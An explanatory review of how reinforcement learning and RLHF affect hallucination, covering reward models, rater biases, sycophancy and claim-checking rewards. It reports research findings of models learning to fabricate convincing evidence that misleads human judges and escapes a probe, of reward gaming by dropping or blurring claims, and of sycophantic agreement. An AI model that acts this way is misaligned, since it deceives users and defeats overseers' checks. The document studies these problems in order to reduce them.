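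*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more success on BeyondAIME, a set of competition maths problems. At t = 0, the trained model never refused, and its accuracy was about the same as after ordinary reinforcement learning. As t rose, its hallucination rate fell quickly, and faster than the rates of the frontier models in the comparison. The rate reached zero at t = 1, but a model that refused everything would also score zero, so this result is weak evidence.

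So far each response has counted as a single answer, which works poorly for longer texts. Kalai and colleagues treat a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they note that counting the falsehoods would be more natural for something like a biography. Suppose a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 36%, so with a threshold of 0.5 for the whole response, the model should refuse to write it. A reader would usually prefer the biography with its doubtful claims marked or left out. Behaviourally calibrated training can teach a model to state its confidence in each claim, so a reader can discard the doubtful ones and keep the rest. Other methods send the claims in a long answer to a fact checker and base the reward on the results.

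## What human raters penalise and what they miss

An older way to score long answers is to show a person two of them and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a reward. Raters don't have to mark any claim as false, so a fabricated claim lowers the reward only if they notice it and mind it enough to choose the other answer.

### From a choice to a reward

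*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, then had contractors rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

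OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. The standard assumption, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes, is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than the other has an 88% chance. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the response the rater chose and r_l is the score of the one the rater rejected. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if the probability was 90%. Training moves the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, so the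 scores change most when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

The last step trains the policy to earn high scores without drifting far from the supervised model it started from, π_SFT. For a prompt x, it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

over its own responses y. The second term is a penalty on responses that the policy has made much more probable than the starting model did, and β sets its strength. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a policy can over-optimise a reward model, finding responses that score well without being good. They used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. In theory, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

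### One invented prize

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two biographies of a chemist, identical except that one credits her with a prize she never won. A rater who notices the fabrication chooses the accurate biography 90% of the time. A rater who misses it sees only an extra detail, and chooses the accurate biography 40% of the time. The table shows the scores that fit each rater's choices, and how often the best policy under those scores would include the prize.

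| Rater | Chooses the accurate biography | Score advantage of the accurate biography | Invented prize after training, β = 1 | Invented prize after training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the invention | 90% | +2.20 | 10% | 0.002% |
| Doesn't notice it | 40% | −0.41 | 60% | 88% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the rater's preferences. With a smaller β, which limits drift less, it exaggerates them, so a mild liking for detail produces a model that almost always invents the prize. If a share n of raters notice the invention, raters as a whole choose the accurate biography 40% + 50% × n of the time. This is more than half only when n is above 20%, so training rewards the invention if fewer than one rater in five notices it.

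A real reward model can't store a verdict on every biography, so it has to generalise from the text, without the raters' reasons for their choices. If nothing in its training identifies a prize in a biography as fictitious, it can only learn features that correlate with rejection, such as a prize that is rare in its training data. A genuine but obrare prize would then lose reward too, and so might a correct conclusion that raters don't recognise, especially if they also prefer familiar text. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't show when the model has little data on such a claim. *RewardUQ* covers reward models that add upper and lower confidence bounds to the score, which would at least mark the score as a guess.

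The score also applies to the whole response. When the policy loses reward for the invented prize, it also becomes less likely to write the true sentences in the same biography. The probability of the true sentences recovers only over many comparisons, because they appear in responses that raters choose as well.

### InstructGPT

Contractors are most likely to notice a fabrication when the prompt contains the source. Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, counting any information that wasn't in the input as hallucination, even if it was true. InstructGPT added such information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

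GPT-3 had neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF, so the drop from 41% to 21% doesn't isolate the effect of human comparisons. A chart in the same paper shows the two stages separately. Models with only supervised fine-tuning made up information less often than those that also went through RLHF, even though contractors preferred the RLHF models' responses overall.

The instructions to contractors may explain part of this. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A helpful answer with an invented detail could therefore win a training comparison and still count as a hallucination in the evaluation. The contractors' choices were also noisy. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors who were not in their training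 data with about 70% accuracy.

RLHF did help with common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit such misconceptions. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the improvement small but significant. When the prompt instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state something false.

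The contractors also had instructions to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT avoided a simple physical inference and replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately. GPT-3 had answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet, so training didn't suppress a correct inference in this case. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and invented support for it by reporting what "some experts believe". Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the two faults, and they thought that more adversarial data could reduce both.

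### GPT-4

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described two kinds of comparison data for reducing hallucination. For one kind, which targeted open-domain errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual, added further labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on both. Users could flag only the errors they noticed.

For closed-domain errors, GPT-4 produced the comparisons itself. It answered a prompt, listed any hallucinations in its answer and rewrote the answer without them. It then checked the rewrite and, if it still found hallucinations, repeated the process up to five times. When it found none, OpenAI added the original and rewritten answers to the reward model's data as a pair. Like the two biographies of the chemist, the two answers are meant to differ only in the fabrications, so they show what to penalise more precisely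 than two unrelated answers would. But GPT-4 decides what counts as a hallucination. If it overlooks one, the preferred answer may still contain it, and if it wrongly lists a true inference, the reward model learns to penalise that inference.

On OpenAI's internal factuality tests, which it designed adversarially, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model. The tests covered nine categories and counted an answer as accurate if it agreed with an ideal human response. GPT-4 also had a different base model, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the new comparison data. TruthfulQA better indicates the effect of post-training. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on it, and RLHF improved its score a lot. OpenAI's system card reports accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. However, OpenAI had not checked whether its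 RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

Post-training also damaged GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, as Kalai and Vempala noted. OpenAI measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave each of the four options. The formula for the best policy shows how this damage may occur. Suppose a calibrated model gives an option a probability of 70%, and so is right 70% of the time in such cases. If the reward model scores that option 0.5 above the alternatives and β is 0.2, training raises its probability to about 97%. The model picks the same option as before, so it is right only 70% of the time.

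### Assertive and detailed answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what influences people when they give an answer a single score. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked the same responses for ten types of error, and a regression estimated how much each type lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source had much smaller effects.

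Scores like these would encourage guessing even more than right-or-wrong grading does. But the responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where refusing is rarely appropriate. Raters may be kinder to "I don't know" when the question has no known answer.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

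Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Assertiveness may raise the score, or better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF on many human comparisons, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They treat this as preliminary evidence, because the models differed in more than their use of RLHF.

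Extra detail can be rewarded in the same way, as in the biography with the invented prize. *FLAME* (2024), which presents a training method designed to improve factual accuracy, reports that the usual rewards favour longer and more detailed answers, which can encourage hallucination. Some developers now penalise length directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, combines a learned reward model with a penalty that grows linearly with the length of the response. This reduces the incentive to add an invented prize, but the penalty applies equally to a necessary step in a correct argument.

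*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On Marketplace, one of the paper's three benchmarks, unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became substantially more frequent. The rise in weasel words suggests that RLHF can make a model vaguer as well as more assertive, because vague wording can please raters without making a claim more accurate.

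### Low scores for hedging

Reward models can inherit the preference for confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues traced overconfidence after RLHF to reward models that favour high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. They proposed two modified versions of PPO to correct the overconfidence.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on the same answers with and without expressions of uncertainty. An unbiased reward model that can judge the answers should rank them in this order: correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. Every reward model tested significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy at preferring it to a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores gives a policy an incentive to remove honest doubt from its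 conclusions, including correct conclusions that are tentative.

The same paper identifies a direction in a reward model's activations that separates hedged from direct wording when the question and answer are the same, and uses it to reduce the bias. After the correction, the reward models more often favoured hedging when the answer was wrong, and were better at recognising correct answers that expressed uncertainty.

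Recent models hedge more when they are wrong, but not by much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones contained a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A reader who relied on hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones would do only slightly better than chance. We would expect these results if training discouraged honest hedging, but they describe finished models, so we can't tell from them which stage of training was responsible.

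People's reactions to hedging depend on where the hedges fall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first added hedges to exactly those turns on which an AI system was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. Another condition placed hedges using a measure of the system's own uncertainty, and only 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of correct turns that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this condition were not statistically significant. If raters react similarly, a model loses reward for hedging a true conclusion. Rewarding hedges therefore helps only if the model can tell which of its conclusions are doubtful.

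### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It leads the model to state falsehoods when the user is mistaken, and can keep it from stating a correct inference the user would dislike. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for its cause in the helpfulness comparisons of Anthropic's public dataset HH-RLHF. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and used Bayesian logistic regression to predict which response people preferred. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features.

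People may prefer agreement because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from visitors to a public website) and Community Alignment (choices by people in five countries). Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

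| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human comparisons don't show a general taste for flattery, and that much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is an important exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Even when raters favour agreement appropriately, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general if most users in the data are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training and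 reweighting the data where necessary.

Models may also be sycophantic before they are trained on any human comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

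One of the benchmarks, which bears directly on fabrication, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushes back. The three base models did so 59% to 78% of the time, and 51% to 61% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then lowered the rate for two models and raised it for the third.

These results considerably weaken the claim that human comparisons are the main cause of sycophancy, but they don't rule out a role for RLHF. The three models learned from preferences through direct preference optimisation or a related method, which needs no separate reward model, so the experiment didn't test the RLHF procedure used for InstructGPT. Supervised demonstrations may also come from older models that developers had already trained on human comparisons. Some of the effect of those comparisons would then appear at the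 supervised stage.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that AI feedback costs much less but raises many of the same concerns, so many systems keep some human supervision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge whose grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions suppressed those values. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that the values in a judge's instructions can increase inappropriate agreement, but not how large the effect usually is.

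### Wrong answers that convince

If raters penalise only the errors they notice, a policy can earn more reward by making its errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In separate runs, they trained it against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena comparisons and against one based on people's judgements of similar arguments.

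In a third run, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write programs. They simulated a hurried rater by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from the RLHF models. The judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and few judges could have read one in full in three minutes. The table shows how their verdicts changed after RLHF.

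| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With two answers to choose from, random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so the judges of the task-specific model did worse than chance. The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes both times, and they spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the run, so a few gullible people did not account for the result.

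The model fabricated evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the fabricated evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model's arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more persuasive. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of a statistic the model had made up. Its programs also became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests that judges wrote for them.

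Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. Errors therefore become persuasive because training rewards convincing errors, not because it uses reinforcement learning.

The experiment used small models from 2023 and judges under time pressure, so the effect may differ in size for current models and for experts with more time. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that evaluators' satisfaction and unverified claims rose together.

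Such errors are also hard to find after training. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had identified the bad outputs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but on the RLHF model the probe did little better than random guessing.

### Giving raters the facts

Giving raters more time may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit, and training against it still made errors more convincing. Two other remedies give the rater or the reward model information that would expose the error.

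Factually Augmented RLHF, a 2023 method for models that answer questions about images, gives the reward model additional facts, such as image captions and the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. If a response describes a dog and the caption mentions only a cat, the reward model can give the response a low score even if it is fluent and detailed. For the chemist's biography, the equivalent would be a list of her prizes.

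The benefit of reference facts depends on how complete they are. If a list includes every prize someone won, any claim that they won another is false. But a caption never mentions everything in an image, and no reference contains every consequence of its facts. Penalising every claim the facts don't support would therefore penalise new correct inferences along with inventions, while penalising only claims that contradict the facts would miss any invention the facts don't cover.

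The other remedy is to show raters a critique written by a language model. The critique might flag that no record of the prize can be found, and the rater can then check. In the example above, if 10% of raters notice the invention unaided, raters as a whole choose the accurate biography 45% of the time, and the training rewards the invention. If the critique raises the share who notice to 50%, raters as a whole choose the accurate biography 65% of the time, and the training penalises the invention.

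Critiques are also better suited than a list of facts to checking conclusions that rest on an argument. A critic can point to a doubtful step, and the rater can judge that step even if the conclusion is new to them. But a mistaken critique can turn a rater against a correct inference, especially one that is too hard for the rater to check. Training the critic by reinforcement learning doesn't by itself prevent this. Wen and colleagues note that researchers tested model-written critiques on subtle, misleading errors as early as 2022, but that most work on assisting raters included no such test.

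## Checking each claim against evidence

A program can look up every claim in a biography, so a model can lose reward for inventing a prize even if no rater would have noticed. People can do the same check, but slowly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite figures for professional fact-checkers of about nine minutes per biography and about $2,000 for 505 biographies. Reinforcement learning needs verdicts on many thousands of new responses, so developers use language models to check the claims.

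### Splitting an answer into claims

Most of these checkers follow a procedure described by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model splits a response into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. A search retrieves passages from a chosen source, and a model judges whether they support each statement. The score is the response's factual precision:

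precision = (atomic facts the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the response)

Claims have to be checked in units smaller than a sentence, because one sentence often mixes truth and error. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts.

Min and colleagues define the score relative to a source that users trust, and make no claim about truth in general. They had annotators check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, as expected from the argument about rarely mentioned birthdays.

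An automated version of the check estimated these scores with an error below 2%. That error is for a model's overall score, where wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out. A reward depends on the verdicts for one response, so it is noisier.

A later checker, *VERISCORE* (2024), extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore extracts all claims. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, so it can check a wider range of topics.

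### One answer under three rewards

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the checker accepts eight and rejects two. A developer can reward the share of claims accepted, which is 0.8. A token-level reward might add 1 point at the end of each accepted claim and subtract 1 at the end of each rejected one. An all-or-nothing reward gives 0, because the answer contains an error. The table compares this answer with other versions.

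| Answer | Share accepted | Token-level total | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight right, two wrong | 0.8 | +6 | 0 |
| One error corrected | 0.9 | +8 | 0 |
| Both errors deleted | 1 | +8 | 1 |
| Both errors corrected | 1 | +10 | 1 |
| Only the surest claim kept | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | No claims to score | 0 | 1 |

The rewards also change the policy in different ways. Under GRPO, a share of 0.8 raises the probability of the whole first answer, including its two errors, if the rest of its group scored lower on average. The all-or-nothing reward lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its eight true claims, whenever another response in the group has no errors. If every response in the group contains an error, this reward produces no update. A token-level reward can lower the probability of the two errors while raising that of the eight true claims.

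Two of the three rewards give one safe claim the same score as ten correct ones. When the reward is the share of claims accepted and that share is 0.8, adding a claim raises the expected share only if the claim has more than an 80% chance of being accepted. Deleting a less certain claim raises the expected share, so more of the remaining claims fall below it. A policy that keeps deleting such claims ends up with only its surest one. The all-or-nothing reward creates the same incentive, because each added uncertain claim lowers the chance that the whole answer passes. With the token-level total, adding any claim with more than an even chance of being accepted raises the expected reward, which encourages detail, including some wrong detail.

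### Preferring the more accurate answer

Tian and colleagues turned claim checks into training data with a method called FactTune. They used Llama-1-7B to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small Llama model judged whether the relevant Wikipedia article supported them. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred response. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people yield up to 13,320 comparisons without any human labels.

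They then trained on the pairs with DPO. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but with β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] in place of the reward model's score, where π_ref is the model before this training. Training therefore directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Each pair records only which response was more accurate, so a pair with accuracy scores of 0.8 and 0.7 counts as much as one with scores of 1 and 0.1.

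The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way was tested on people and medical conditions not used in training. Its error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's own version, which was trained with human comparisons. FactTune produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning alone on both tasks. It therefore didn't gain precision by saying less, although its preference rule allows this. One possible reason is that all the training responses were short paragraphs, which left little room for shortening.

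A second version of FactTune uses no sources. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group of equivalent ones. This rewards consistent answers, so a misconception that the model repeats every time gets the highest score. The version that checks Wikipedia gave better results and became a common baseline for later methods, including one that trains against an adversarial critic.

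### Rewards for single statements

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), a method that assigns rewards to individual statements. The model being trained checks its own responses. It extracts the statements from each sentence, compares them with passages from Wikipedia and labels each one as correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages don't settle whether the statement is correct. The model also grades how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5.

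Correct statements receive a positive reward, while false and unverifiable ones receive a negative reward. The size of the reward grows with the statement's grade, so a wrong birthplace can receive a larger penalty than a wrong minor detail. The program assigns this reward to the token where the statement ends, and PPO then updates the policy.

To discourage short answers, Wen, Lou and colleagues add a second reward for each sentence. This reward rises with the logarithm of the combined informativeness of the sentence's statements, so the first few informative statements add much more than later ones. Sentences with little information receive a penalty.

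Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on HotpotQA, another question set (SQuADv2) and biographies. Average precision rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen. FactTune's method, applied to the same Llama model, reached 64.5%.

The effect on detail differed between the models. In biographies, Llama's correct facts per response barely changed (17.6 before training, 17.3 after), while its incorrect facts fell from 12.5 to 11.0. Qwen's correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5 and its incorrect facts from 23.1 to 15.5. Qwen also answered only 59% of the biography prompts, down from 73%. The second reward therefore didn't prevent Qwen from giving less information.

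Giving each statement its own reward helped. Llama's average precision was 64.7% when Wen, Lou and colleagues combined the same feedback into one number per response, and 66.9% when they rewarded whole sentences.

The choice of checker had a larger effect on length. When Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's responses instead of Llama, correct facts in biographies fell to 6.8 per response and incorrect ones to 2.8. Average precision was 67.9%, almost the same as with self-checking, so looking only at precision would have missed the loss of more than half the correct detail. Wen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a model checking itself may approve its own errors. They used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, for the final evaluation.

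### Checking the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and they can reach a correct answer through invented steps. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the claims in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini splits the chain of thought into atomic facts and compares them with retrieved reference material. The reward includes up to 1 point for the share of facts that the material supports. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. The response also gains or loses 1 point for its format.

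If we count only the points for the answer, attempting one earns an average of 3p − 1, where p is the chance of being right. This is more than the 1 point for refusing only when p is above two thirds, so KnowRL combines a claim check with a fairly high confidence threshold.

Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model therefore answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after training, so the improvement consisted entirely of refusals replacing errors.

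The claim check contributed little to the reduction in wrong answers. Rewarding only the format gave 74.0% wrong answers, and adding the claim check, which rewards the share of supported facts, raised this to 80.7%. Adding points for answers and refusals instead lowered it to 60.7%, close to the 57.7% for the full reward. On Chinese questions, using these points without the claim check gave far fewer wrong answers than the full reward (41.0% against 58.3%). TruthRL, which has no claim check, did slightly worse than KnowRL on SimpleQA with the DeepSeek model (61.0% wrong) and slightly better with the other model.

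The claim check may have improved the reasoning itself. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 39.4% with the format reward alone and 47.5% with the format and fact rewards. The evidence is weak, because accuracy was only 36.9% with the full reward.

Responses became much shorter during KnowRL training. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model stopping its pointless invention about facts it doesn't know. Their factual reward would also favour a short chain that states only safe facts, because one supported fact is enough for the full point, although a chain with no facts scores 0.

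### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward at Meta to prevent such shortcuts in long answers. If the checker extracts T claims and finds support for F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term is close to precision. The second increases with each supported claim, but by less as the number grows. In the third, B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

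The checker is a faster implementation of VeriScore that takes under five seconds per response instead of two minutes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Llama 4 to write 7,000 questions that call for factual answers. They used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

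| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

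The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in this experiment, so rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that it does. The answers became less relevant instead. In an early run, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model said that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The "+ 1" in the first term may explain why the answers didn't get shorter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. A single correct claim scores 1/2, while the ten-claim answer with two errors scores 8/11, or 0.73. Without the "+ 1", they would score 1 and 0.8.

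The paper's main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to zero. The detail term therefore did not contribute to the model's gain of 23.1 percentage points in precision or its 23% increase in supported claims. A developer can use that term to trade some relevance for detail, as the last two rows show.

Supervised fine-tuning came closer to raising precision simply by making fewer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell to 17.5 per answer. They limited DPO training to pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because the more accurate response in a pair tends to be shorter. This kept supported claims at 25.7 per answer, but GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better only 37.8% of the time.

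Other researchers reward recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. Because nobody can list every relevant fact, VeriScore estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a constant K. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K to the median number of supported claims in model responses on the topic. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With K = 10, the ten-claim answer with two errors scores 0.8, and a single correct claim scores 0.18. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call this constant semi-arbitrary and note that it can push recall above 1.

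*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the constant with a checklist, for each question, of facts that the original model already expresses and a checker has verified. A policy loses recall reward when it leaves out listed facts. A true conclusion that the original model never expressed is not on the checklist, so it adds nothing to recall.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, score the response as a whole instead of counting claims. Their verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares the response with passages retrieved from the web. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR. They trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on factual prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

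Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the share of claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers that a separate checker found unsupported fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. Training the same model on VeriScore's share of supported claims lowered the unsupported share to 40.6%, while DPO lowered it to 53.4% and supervised fine-tuning to 60.9%.

The larger difference was in overall quality. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 54.7 before training, 53.9 after training with binary RAR and 42.2 after training on the share of supported claims. The model trained on the share had learned to write vague, trivially true statements and to add correct but irrelevant facts. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.3 points after training on the share.

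Binary RAR made answers much shorter, mostly by removing wrong claims. Biographies by Qwen3-8B went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

GRPO may partly explain why an all-or-nothing reward works better than continuous scores. It normalises rewards within each group of responses, so a group split evenly between 0.80 and 0.82 gets the same advantages as one split evenly between 0 and 1. The 0.02 difference may come from a phrase that the claim extractor handles differently. An all-or-nothing reward gives both responses 0, so this difference doesn't affect training.

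Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that continuous rewards are easier to exploit, but the one they tested had no relevance term. Meta's experiment also lost quality when it rewarded precision alone, and adding relevance restored that quality even though the reward was still continuous. Their comparison is therefore evidence against rewarding precision alone, and doesn't show whether binary RAR is better than Meta's combined reward.

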